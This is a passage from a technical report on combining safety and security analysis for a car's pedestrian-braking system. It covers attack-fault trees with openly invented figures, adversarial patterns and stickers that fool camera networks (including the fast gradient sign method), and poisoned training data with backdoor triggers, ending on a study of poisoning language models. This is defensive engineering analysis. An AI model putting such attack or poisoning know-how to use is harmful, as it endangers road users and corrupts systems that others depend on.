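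The exercise can't establish Walsh and colleagues' conclusion that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, because no other Blue team defended the same swarm with a catalogue or with no method. The totals also don't show whether the attacks Blue anticipated were the ones that failed. Even if the 21 attacks were a random sample of all possible attacks, which they weren't, missing 11 would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 32% to 72%. One exercise can show that a particular gap exists, such as the missing defence against distraction, and identify which measures need a physical test.

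### Likelihoods and labour

STPA-Sec does not estimate likelihoods. Analysts consider whether a command could lead to a hazard in the worst circumstances, and they list every scenario in which it could. In the invented figures, attacks on both sensors cause 200 times as many cases of H1 as the same number of attacks on the camera alone, but the list would not show this difference.

Supporters of the method reply that nobody knows how often attacks will happen, and that removing a weakness stops even attacks nobody has thought of yet. Yu and colleagues compare this to reinforcing a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. The argument works well for messages to the brakes, which engineers know how to authenticate at modest cost, but badly for the camera network. Sinha and colleagues observe that researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade and made little progress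 in resisting them, so nobody knows how to remove this weakness. The team has to put its constraints around the network instead, for instance on the radar or the car's speed, and each of these costs money or makes the car less useful. To choose between them, the team needs some estimate of how feasible the attacks are, which has to come from another method.

The wargame's instruction to the Blue team, to prioritize measures that help in many scenarios, is a partial substitute. A team can follow it by counting the scenarios each measure helps in, without estimating probabilities. But a measure that helps in ten far-fetched scenarios would then rank above one that helps against a single easy attack, so the count is better for choosing between measures of similar cost than for deciding what to leave undefended.

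STPA-Sec takes a lot of work. Suppose the braking example has ten commands, including the development decisions. With four ways for each to go wrong, four places in the loop and two kinds of cause, the team has 320 questions to answer, in addition to drawing the data flows. STPA with STPA-Sec was also the slowest method in the cargo ship comparison, though partly because of what the researchers counted. The team can reuse much of the work, because a new version of the camera network changes few of the commands. It can also limit STPA-Sec to decisions where several parts or people interact, such as braking and releasing updates, and use FMVEA for the connectors and cables.

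## Combining failures and attacks in one tree

STPA-Sec produces a list of scenarios without likelihoods, and each row of an FMVEA covers only one cause. A tree diagram can fill both gaps for a single hazard. It shows which failures and attack steps have to coincide to cause the hazard, and a team that has likelihoods for them can calculate how often that would happen.

### Fault trees and attack trees

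In *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*, Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues trace fault trees to a 1961 Bell Labs study of a ballistic missile. The engineer writes the outcome to be prevented at the top of the tree, its possible causes below it, and the causes of those causes below them. The branches end in leaves, events that need no further explanation, such as the failure of one component. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate requires all the events below it to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) lists ISO 26262 and the US aviation and nuclear regulators among those that call for the method.

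Attack trees, which security engineers adopted in the 1990s, look like fault trees but have an attacker's goal at the top and attack steps as leaves. In an example from *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), the goal is to learn someone's PIN. The attacker can either steal the victim's notebook or both intercept transactions and exploit weak encryption. Each option is a minimal cut set, a combination of leaves that is just enough to cause the event at the top. Doing all three would also work, but it isn't minimal.

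### Ways of joining the trees

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways to combine the analysis of failures and attacks. The simplest is to attach an attack tree under a leaf of a fault tree. If the safety team's tree has the leaf "the camera reports no pedestrian", the security team adds the ways an attacker could cause that beneath it. This suits teams that already have separate trees. But the connections run only from attacks to failures, so the tree can't show a failure that helps an attacker, such as a broken lock on the workshop's diagnostic port.

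*Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) introduced attack-fault trees, in which any leaf can be either an attack or an accidental failure. Attack-defence trees contain attacks and countermeasures but no accidental failures. Attack-fault-defence trees contain all three.

### Why the two kinds of leaf need different numbers

A component fails at some rate regardless of intent, but an attack step happens only if someone decides to try it, so the step has a cost, a required skill level, and a chance of success if tried. The gates also work differently for attacks because an attacker can choose the best path. In the table, event *a* has probability *p* and cost *c*, and event *b* has probability *q* and cost *d*.

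| Gate | Condition | Probability for failures | Probability for an attacker | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | *a* and *b* both occur | *p* × *q* | *p* × *q* | *c* + *d* |
| OR | At least one occurs | *p* + *q* − *p* × *q* | The larger of *p* and *q* | The smaller of *c* and *d* |
| Sequence | *a* occurs, then *b* | Not used here | *p* × *q* | *c* + *d*, or only *c* if *a* fails |

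The products assume that the events are independent. In the sequence gate, *q* is the chance that *b* works after *a* has worked. An attacker who gives up when *a* fails spends *c* + *p* × *d* on average.

The OR gate matters for H2, braking hard for nothing, because either sensor can trigger the brakes. Suppose attacks that create a false pedestrian succeed as often as the invented attacks that hide one, 30% of the time for the camera and 20% for the radar. The attacker's formula gives 30%, and the formula for failures gives 44%. Stoelinga and colleagues found that all six combined methods they examined ignore this difference. However, the attacker's formula is right only for someone who can try just one sensor, since attacking both in the same encounter has a 44% chance of success.

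*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) avoids the problem by separating the attacker's decisions from chance. An attempt has a cost but no probability. A step that works only sometimes becomes an AND gate that joins the attempt to a success event with its own probability. For each set of attempts the attacker could choose, the analyst calculates the result with the formulas for failures.

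Teams that have no success rates for attacks can use feasibility ratings instead. Steiner and Liggesmeyer assign probabilities to failures and ratings of low, medium or high to attacks in the same tree. A camera attack combined with a chance radar miss might then get "one in 1,000, medium", which keeps the probability and the rating separate.

### The tree for H1

H1 occurs when neither sensor reports the pedestrian. The tree below covers only the sensors, not other causes such as a blocked brake command. All its figures are invented.

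- H1: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian (AND)
  - The camera reports nobody (OR)
    - It misses the pedestrian by chance: one in 1,000 encounters
    - Someone attacks it (AND) and the attack works: 30% of attempts
  - The radar reports nobody (OR)
    - It misses the pedestrian by chance: one in 1,000 encounters
    - Someone attacks it (AND) and the attack works: 20% of attempts

An attacker has four options. Suppose a pattern that deceives the camera costs €500 and equipment to deceive the radar costs €5,000.

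| Attacker's choice | Cost | Calculation | Chance of H1 in that encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | €0 | 0.001 × 0.001 | One in a million |
| Camera only | €500 | 0.3 × 0.001 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Radar only | €5,000 | 0.001 × 0.2 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Both | €5,500 | 0.3 × 0.2 | 6% |

The last three rows leave out the chance that an attack fails and the sensor then misses the pedestrian anyway. Including it would only raise the 6% to 6.04%.

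The first row applies to every encounter and the others only to encounters under attack, so the team can't add the rows directly. If one encounter in 10,000 involves attacks on both sensors, the total is the seven cases per million calculated earlier, six of them from attacks.

No sensible attacker would choose the radar alone, because it costs ten times as much as the camera and works less often. The other three options form a Pareto front, meaning the attacker can improve the odds only by paying more. An extra €5,000 makes H1 200 times as likely, and the defender's best way to prevent that increase is to protect the radar.

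Attackers may do better if they can see which components are faulty before they act. In an example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, a system shuts down if either of two components stops working. A component stops only if it is both faulty and attacked. Each has a 50% chance of being faulty, and each attack costs 10. An attacker who has to choose in advance must attack both components, at a cost of 20, to get a 75% chance of success. An attacker who can see the faults first has the same chance of success but only needs to attack one faulty component, and spends nothing if neither is faulty. This costs at most 10, and 7.5 on average.

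In the braking example, an outsider can't tell when the radar is about to miss a pedestrian, but can see when snow has covered the sensor. If the snow blinds the radar, the €500 pattern succeeds 30% of the time instead of 0.03%. The car should therefore not keep driving normally with one sensor covered, even if the camera alone is good enough in ordinary traffic.

### Adding a defence

A defence leaf represents a protective measure. In *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025), an inhibition gate stops an event from spreading up the tree while the defence is active. Safety engineers can misread the name. In an ordinary fault tree, an inhibit gate lets an event through when the condition beside it holds (*A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs*, 2023).

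Suppose the manufacturer adds a monitor that detects 90% of successful radar attacks and slows the car in time. An attack then gets past both the radar and the monitor in 2% of attempts, and an attack on both sensors causes H1 in 0.6% of attempts (0.3 × 0.02). Attacks now add 0.6 cases per million encounters instead of 6, and the total falls from 7 to 1.6. Most of the remaining cases are accidents, so a second radar monitor would achieve little.

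This calculation assumes that the attacker leaves the monitor alone. If the attacker can try to disable it first, the tree needs a sequence gate. If that attempt works half the time and otherwise changes nothing, the chance of H1 is 6% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 3.3%, and the total rises to 4.3 per million. The monitor now cuts the chance that an attack on both sensors succeeds by 45%, instead of 90%. Including a defence as a leaf with no attacks beneath it will usually make the defence look more effective than it is.

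### When two branches share a cause

Kolb and colleagues point out that fault trees and attack trees assume that all leaves are statistically independent. Learned components can easily break this assumption. Suppose the manufacturer uses a second neural network to interpret the radar signal, and the same contractor labels the training data for both networks. One of the contractor's workers labels people carrying a certain kind of umbrella as empty road. Both networks learn to miss these people, who appear in one encounter in 10,000.

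Whenever the camera misses someone because of the umbrella, the radar does too, so the umbrellas cause 100 cases of H1 per million encounters. One more occurs by chance, for a total of 101. An analyst who puts a separate leaf for poisoned data under each sensor would raise each miss rate from 0.001 to 0.0011. Multiplying the two rates gives only 1.2 cases per million, which is too low by a factor of more than 80.

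The remedy is to draw the poisoned dataset once and connect it to both branches. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) describes a gate for this purpose, the functional dependency, in which one trigger disables several components. In the paper's example, a power failure turns off both an alarm and the security cameras.

A diagram with a shared leaf is no longer strictly a tree, and working upwards from the leaves can give wrong answers. Stoelinga and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has to do *a* or *b*, and also *b* or *c*. Step *a* takes 3 units of time, *b* takes 2 and *c* takes 4. Working upwards, the analyst picks *b* under both gates because it is faster and gets a total of 4, but the attacker has to do *b* only once, which takes 2. Software can find the right answer by considering each leaf in turn, once as if it had happened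 and once as if it hadn't. The computation can grow exponentially with the size of the diagram, although good heuristics usually keep it manageable.

Two leaves can be different events and still depend on each other. Suppose a cheaper car replaces the radar with a second camera network, and both networks started from the same pretrained model. If 30% of patterns fool each network and the failures are independent, 9% of patterns fool both. If 80% of the patterns that fool the first network also fool the second, 24% fool both. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence because it gives each event a table of probabilities that depend on other events. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) notes that Bayesian networks generalise fault trees. To get the 80% figure, the team still has to test the same patterns on both networks.

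### What researchers have analysed with these trees

Seven of the 14 methods in Kolb and colleagues' survey combine fault trees and attack trees. None added a new kind of gate or a new measure for how safety and security affect each other. The largest attack-fault tree in the survey's comparison had 24 gates. The most realistic cases included an oil pipeline and an electrical grid.

Soltani and colleagues' satellite study is more practical, because it concerns a product that the Argentine company Ascentio was developing to let satellite operators rent ground stations through the cloud. The study lists 22 cut sets, ten of which consist of a single event. Six have no effective defence, including an insider attack, malware and human error. One measure, called "Seg" in the tree, removes ten cut sets, but it may not be the most valuable, because each of those ten needs two attack steps, while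 a single insider is enough. The study has no probabilities to compare them.

In *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) propose a language for querying such trees with defences switched on or off. In one of their cases, an analyst can ask whether activating Gridshield, which protects the power grid by limiting how fast electric cars charge, always prevents a physical overload. They conclude from their tree that large attacks are unlikely without an insider, although they give no probabilities. An analyst can use a tree of this kind to show that an attack requires an insider, but not to estimate how likely an insider is to help.

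Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, generate most of the attack-fault tree automatically. Their toolchain, SAFT-GT, inspects the software running on a drone's control system, looks up known vulnerabilities in public databases, and attaches the resulting attack trees to fault trees that a safety expert has drawn by hand. For the hazard of injuring a person, a fault tree of 33 nodes grew into an attack-fault tree of 1,845 nodes, 814 of them gates. A full run took about 15 minutes, mostly spent searching the database and identifying installed packages. Pekaric and colleagues call such large models rather unrealistic, because the text search also finds vulnerabilities that may not apply.

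Seven experts, all from research, discussed SAFT-GT at a workshop but did not use it. Six of them rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable and the rest were neutral. One expert was sceptical about relying on the calculated figures.

That scepticism is reasonable. SAFT-GT converts a public score for the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability into a constant rate, −ln(1 − score) divided by 30 days. A score of 10% gives an average wait of about 285 days. But the score covers exploitation anywhere in the world, not attacks on this drone. Pekaric and colleagues also describe it as covering the 12 months after disclosure rather than 30 days, which would make the rate about 12 times lower. They sensibly recommend using the result only to compare configurations of the same system, but even then a change in the scores could reflect attackers'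 interest in other systems.

Trees that include a learned component seem to be very rare. *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel to Support Safety and Security*, by Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues, has the closest example. Its tree covers a highly automated car that brakes for no reason and causes a rear collision, which is close to H2. One leaf is a fault in the front camera's recognition system, and other branches show malicious updates by USB stick or over the network. The tree has no probabilities and doesn't break the recognition fault down into causes such as low sun, poisoned labels or a deceptive pattern, so it can't help a team decide what to fix in the learned component. SAFT-GT would not fill this gap, because it relies on a database of software vulnerabilities, which has no entry for a patterned jacket.

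### Guessed values and attackers who adapt

The calculations for H1 depend on the values at the leaves, and most of those would be guesses. The team could instead leave a value open and solve for it, as André and colleagues do for the time and cost of attack steps. In the braking example, if the other invented figures hold, radar attacks must succeed less than 3.3% of the time for attacks to cause fewer cases of H1 than chance does. With the monitor, they succeed 2% of the time, which meets this threshold, but they would exceed it if an attacker could disable the monitor half the time. A threshold like this is easier to defend than a guessed success rate because the team can test whether the radar meets it.

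A success rate for a learned component can also mean two things. If attacks on the camera work 30% of the time, each pattern might work on 30% of occasions, or 30% of patterns might work every time. In the second case, someone with a copy of the network can find a pattern that always works and use it. The chance of defeating both sensors then rises from 6% to 20%, although the tree and the test results are the same. The team should therefore record how often the best pattern works as well as the average.

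Simple trees also leave out repeated attempts. An attacker who tries ten times, with an independent 6% chance each time, has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Stoelinga and colleagues propose modelling the attacker and defender as players in a game that unfolds over time. This model would be more realistic, but it would need even more values that nobody has measured.

Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, since each new leaf needs a value and may share a cause with leaves elsewhere. A detailed tree is also useful to an attacker, so the team should restrict who can see it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes a completed fault tree for security as an "attack handbook". For H1, it makes sense to stop dividing a branch once the team can test the leaf directly. The team can measure how often a pattern fools the camera network, but if it split that leaf into the attacker's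 motives and skills, it would have to guess several values instead.

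## Analysing adversarial examples that target perception

A team can measure how often a printed pattern fools the camera network, but that rate doesn't show whether the car would then do something dangerous. It also isn't obvious who should measure it, because the pattern is an attack but never touches the car's electronics.

### How ISO 21448 explains dangerous behaviour without a fault

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) models hazardous behaviour as starting from a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. An insufficiency stays harmless until a triggering condition, such as low sun, activates it. The component then gives a wrong output, which can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle.

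In one example from the standard, which is very close to H2, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The functional insufficiency is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. For a missed object, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) counts the object itself as part of the triggering condition, along with anything that made it harder to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. For H1, the triggering condition could be a pedestrian in low sun or in a patterned jacket.

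The standard also distinguishes single-point insufficiencies, which lead directly to hazardous behaviour, from multiple-point ones, which do so only in combination with others. In the braking example, the camera network's weakness is multiple-point for H1, because the radar has to miss the pedestrian too, but single-point for H2, because either sensor alone can trigger the brakes.

### Why both teams may leave out a sticker

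ISO 21448 excludes "cybersecurity threats" but doesn't define them. Its table of hazard causes assigns any "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. Its definition of misuse also excludes altering the system and using it with the intention to cause harm. The standard's 2019 predecessor acknowledged that security risks can lead to hazardous behaviour but did not address them either.

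A safety team can therefore reasonably leave out a sticker that someone has put on a road sign to deceive cars. But the sticker also fits the row of the same table that assigns the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including other road users and passive infrastructure, to ISO 21448, and the definition of a triggering condition doesn't mention intent.

A security team may leave a sticker attack out of its threat analysis because nobody has forged a message, opened a port or changed a file. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, experts put such a case outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, had misled a Tesla into the wrong lane with small changes to the road. The robotics professor Missy Cummings told Fortune (2020) that this kind of attack is dangerous because "you don't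 have to access the system to hack it".

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the sticker attack belongs in the TARA if the team counts the network's sensitivity to patterns as a vulnerability. But *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) points out that the standard covers the management of security risk, not specific attacks. A team could therefore follow the standard without considering the sticker attack.

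### Whether a pattern is a triggering condition

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at Bosch, treats adversarial examples as a safety concern. It gives the example of an adversarial patch that makes a network miss a stop sign, so that the car may not stop. The paper traces the error to brittleness, which means that the network's output can change greatly when an image is altered in a way that leaves its meaning intact. Changes in lighting, weather and sensor noise can expose brittleness, as can an attack. The best argument for including adversarial patterns in the safety analysis is that safety and security teams would otherwise study the same weakness separately.

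*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) notes that researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity topic, and argues for including them in work on ISO 21448. It also suggests using universal adversarial examples, which work on many different images, to simulate bad weather and sensor failures in tests. This suggestion is less convincing, because fog and an optimised pattern may cause errors for different reasons, and the survey presents no experiment showing that the pattern can substitute for fog.

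The simplest objection is that the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so an assessor could reject a safety case that relies on it to cover attacks. A more serious objection is that, unlike low sun, an attacker can respond to a correction by looking for another pattern. A safety team that adds "printed pattern" to its list of conditions might test one pattern, see the car brake and close the entry.

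The objections are about how to rate and test the pattern, not how it leads to a hazard. It therefore makes sense to describe the attack with the ISO 21448 model and use the TARA to assess the attacker's access, knowledge and resources.

### Replacing a rate with a search

Engineers usually test a network on images that approximate a random sample of ordinary driving. Suppose that one in a million possible patterns fools the camera. A test of 100,000 random patterns would then have about a 90% chance of finding none of them. An attacker with a copy of the network doesn't need to choose patterns at random. Yan and Yin describe a basic method, the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image *x* in one step:

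*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇*g*(*x*))

The function *g* measures the network's error, and its gradient ∇*g* shows how the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The method brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. Each change may be too small to notice, but together they can change the output. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times. An attacker who prints the pattern also has to search for one that works from different distances and angles and in different light.

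Driving data can't show how often such attacks will happen, so the usual acceptance criterion is unsuitable. ISO's example is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A matching validation target might be no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. A car could meet both and still brake for every copy of a certain poster. The standard also allows qualitative criteria, so the team can set a condition that doesn't depend on how often attacks happen.

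One option is to specify what the attacker knows and how long they have to search. For example, testers who have access to the network and know its defences might get 20 days to find the best pattern they can. The car would then pass if it behaved safely in all 30 test approaches to that pattern. If the approaches are independent, a pass shows with 95% confidence that the pattern causes the hazard less than about 10% of the time. Showing a rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 approaches without a failure. These figures apply only to the pattern tested, so the team also has to record how thoroughly the testers searched.

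Another option is a design rule, such as requiring radar confirmation before the camera can trigger hard braking. This removes the need to test every pattern, but it can delay braking for a real pedestrian.

### Attacks on sign recognition in production cars

The most informative measurements on production cars concern traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks work on such cars. They used four of five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and labelled them C1 to C4 without revealing which was which. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limit signs, and C2 recognised both.

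The researchers chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use printed stickers to stop a network from detecting a sign. They designed each attack on two publicly available networks and then tried it on the cars without knowing what software the cars used. They ran the tests at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Three attacks, two networks and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times.

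Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both against C2's recognition of stop signs, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The attacks had averaged 51.6% when their inventors tested them on unfamiliar networks. FTE had fooled one unnamed production car in its inventors' tests, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory was a major reason for the failures. To test this, they showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign every time, while C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds.

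Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work every time the car could recognise and store it. It also makes it easier to create a false sign, because one success is enough. If the car has *m* chances to recognise and store a sign, and the attack works on each independently with probability *x*, the probability of hiding a real sign is *x*ᵐ and the probability of creating a false one is 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. With a 50% success rate and five chances, these probabilities are 3.1% and 96.9%.

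Their system-level metrics extend this calculation to success rates that vary with distance:

SysHA = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*d*/*nvt*) for hiding a sign

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*d*/*nvt*) for creating one

The distance *d* at which the car normally detects a sign is divided into *n* stretches, and the attack works in a share *f*ᵢ of the video frames in stretch *i*. The car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign, so it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to do so. The table compares the average success per frame with SysHA for stop signs.

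| Hiding attack | Per frame, known network | SysHA, known network | Per frame, six other networks | SysHA, six other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it is weak over a single range of distances. On the known network, FTE worked in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres of the sign but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car with a memory would have stored the sign. SIB can also create false signs, scoring 87.6% at this on the known network and 64.2% on the others. The choice of metric can change which improvements seem worthwhile. One refinement to RP2 raised its per-frame success at creating false signs by 22 percentage points, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

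Memory can't fully explain the results on the cars, because C1 had no such memory and still resisted all six attacks on it. Both successful attacks were against C2, which had it. The metrics also multiply success rates across stretches of distance as if they were independent. If a pattern that works at one distance usually works at the next, SysHA is too low and SysAA is too high.

The tests probably underestimate the danger of hiding attacks at normal speeds. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph but in under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it would have far fewer chances to recognise the sign. With only three runs, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts all sales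 of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

A later test supports the prediction that false signs are easier to create. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a test in which two production cars drove past fake signs, ten times per scenario. A false speed limit or "children crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. The attack and the cars were different, so the result doesn't show that memory was the reason.

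Unlike signs, pedestrians move, so a car that remembered a pedestrian until it had passed the spot might brake for someone who had already left. The braking example therefore can't rely on a long memory to prevent H1. But the advantage for false detections applies to H2 if a single frame is enough to trigger the brakes. Requiring three detections in a row would help, but at 20 frames a second and 50 km/h, the car would travel 1.4 metres further before braking for a real pedestrian.

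### When a fooled network leads to a dangerous car

A driver can ignore a wrong sign shown on a dashboard, and further processing in a self-driving car can correct an error, so a perception error does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that caused over 70% of detections to fail could have no effect on a full driving system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites the opposite result for lane centring, where patches on the road made the car leave its lane before a driver could react.

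Other attacks have affected driving, at least in simulation. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against planners, networks that turn sensor data into a path for the car. On one recorded drive, the collision rate for two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but this could be as little as an increase from one collision to two in six tries. The result across many drives is stronger, with the share of cases with an unsafely short time to collision rising from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) simulated mirrors that make a LiDAR detect a false obstacle. The car braked from over 25 km/h to a stop in about a second and the car behind hit it, so the simulation showed the full sequence from H2 to a loss.

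For H1, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test with a patch on a sheet of A4 paper. A pedestrian stood still with the patch on their chest while a car approached at about 7 km/h with a camera recording. The patch was effective against object detectors, but the test didn't show whether an emergency braking system would have stopped the car.

Some attacks reported in 2026 work only on certain types of system. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that signs with misleading text made a driving system ignore pedestrians in 81.8% of cases. UC Santa Cruz (2026) attributes the weakness to models that process both images and language, so the attack doesn't apply to the camera network in the braking example. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*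 (2026) describes striped patterns that make a system misjudge its distance from an obstacle. This attack could matter if the carmaker later used a camera to estimate distance.

There seems to be no published test from 2026 of a printed pattern against a production car's own emergency braking. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches that divert a car onto a route the attacker chooses, but it used a small Donkey Car on indoor tracks. The clearest case involving driverless vehicles in traffic comes from real incidents. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver has been immobilising Waymo taxis with cones, which the cars treat as no-go zones. The cars recognise the cones correctly, so making the network more robust to adversarial patterns would not prevent this.

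### Entries for H1 and H2

The entries below apply this analysis to the braking example. Their details and figures are invented, and attacks that create a false pedestrian are assumed to succeed as often as attacks that hide a real one.

| Field | H1: failing to brake for a pedestrian | H2: braking hard for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | L1: injury to the pedestrian | L2 and L3: injury to people in this car or a following car, and damage |
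| Functional insufficiency | The network can overlook a person because of a pattern on their clothes | The network can mistake a printed pattern for a person |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian in a patterned jacket crosses the road | The car approaches a patterned poster at 50 km/h |
| Attacker's access | Control over what a pedestrian wears; a copy of the network for designing the pattern | A place to put the poster; a copy of the network for designing the pattern |
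| Wrong output | The camera reports nobody | The camera reports a pedestrian |
| What else has to happen | The radar misses the pedestrian, and the pattern keeps working until it is too late to stop | Nothing for H2; for a collision, another car has to be following closely |
| Chance of the hazard per attack | 3 in 10,000 for the camera alone, 6% for both sensors | 30% for the camera alone |
| Frequency of attacks | Unknown; use a feasibility rating | Unknown; use a feasibility rating |
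| Acceptance criterion | With the best pattern found in 20 days, the car stops for a dummy in 30 of 30 approaches | With the best pattern found in 20 days, the car never brakes hard in 30 approaches |
| Proposed measure | Slow down if the radar is covered or disturbed | Above 30 km/h, brake only gently until the radar confirms the detection |
| Missing evidence | Closed-track tests with the radar working, covered and under attack | Closed-track tests with posters at different distances and angles |
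| Responsible | Network team, with radar specialists | Network team, with brake specialists |

The proposed measure for H2 could make H1 worse, so it has to go through the procedure for conflicting requirements. Training the network on adversarial examples has to go through the same procedure because it can reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

The 30% success rate must describe whole approaches to the pattern, not single frames. If it described frames, and the car had ten independent chances to detect a pedestrian on each approach, a pattern designed to hide a pedestrian would succeed every time in only 6 approaches per million, while one designed to create a false pedestrian would succeed at least once in 97% of approaches. The team should therefore reject any test report that gives a success rate without stating what counts as one attempt.

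## Analysing poisoned training data and backdoors

A patterned jacket works as an attack only if the finished camera network happens to have a weakness that someone can find. An attacker with access to the training data can create one. The car then has the fault when it leaves the factory, so poisoning resembles a design error more than a break-in.

### A systematic fault with an author

Safety engineers distinguish random faults, which arise in use (when a radar component wears out, for example), from systematic faults, which are already present when development ends. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of specification errors that cause a failure only under particular inputs or environmental conditions. *What is the difference between Random Hardware Failure and Systematic Failure?* (The GSEG, 2022) quotes the ISO 26262 definition, under which only a change to the design, the manufacturing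 process or similar factors can eliminate a systematic failure. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, explains that random hardware failures have to meet numerical targets. Engineers control systematic failures through rigorous development and leave them out of those numbers.

Poisoned training data causes a systematic fault, which enters during development and remains even if hardware such as a camera is replaced. Unlike an ordinary design error, it is planned. Programmers could plant deliberate faults long before machine learning. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) describes developers who hide a "logic bomb" in a critical system, where it lies dormant until a secret signal arrives. A reviewer might spot such code by reading it, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading the millions of numbers that make up a neural network.

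Not everyone accepts the label "systematic". In *Failure Modes in ML*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor argues that machine learning failures are like systematic ones because they follow from the learning process and its data, and another questions this. A worked example from BSI, the British standards body, attributes a network's errors to functional insufficiencies and mentions systematic faults only in the computer that runs it. A team that treats poisoning this way may try to estimate how often a triggering condition occurs on the road, even though the attacker decides how often it occurs.

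Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* describes a systematic fault as a weakness in all products of a type. A backdoor in a car's camera network is such a fault, because every car with that version of the network has it. If a sticker triggers the backdoor, one sticker beside a busy road can make every affected car that passes brake hard, whereas a worn radar endangers only people near one car.

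Ordinary testing will not reveal a backdoor if the trigger is absent, and even a trigger that is present can go unnoticed. In the invented umbrella case, people with umbrellas appear in one encounter in 10,000, so a test of 100,000 encounters includes about ten of them. The camera already misses about 100 other pedestrians in such a test, give or take ten by chance, so a total of 110 looks normal. Testers would clearly see the problem if they counted people with umbrellas separately, because the camera would miss all ten, but they would have to think of doing so.

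Two redundant channels can also share the fault, as in the umbrella case. If a second network interpreted the radar signal and always reacted to the same trigger as the camera network, the invented camera attacks would cause 30 cases of H1 per million encounters instead of 0.03.

Deliberate poisoning also may not have a permanent fix. exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* reports that the committee behind the random and systematic categories thought systematic failures could be permanently fixed. That is reasonable for a badly chosen component, but someone who has poisoned one dataset may still work at the contractor and can poison the next, this time with a trigger that avoids the new tests.

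### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this on language models. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Through the training data they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

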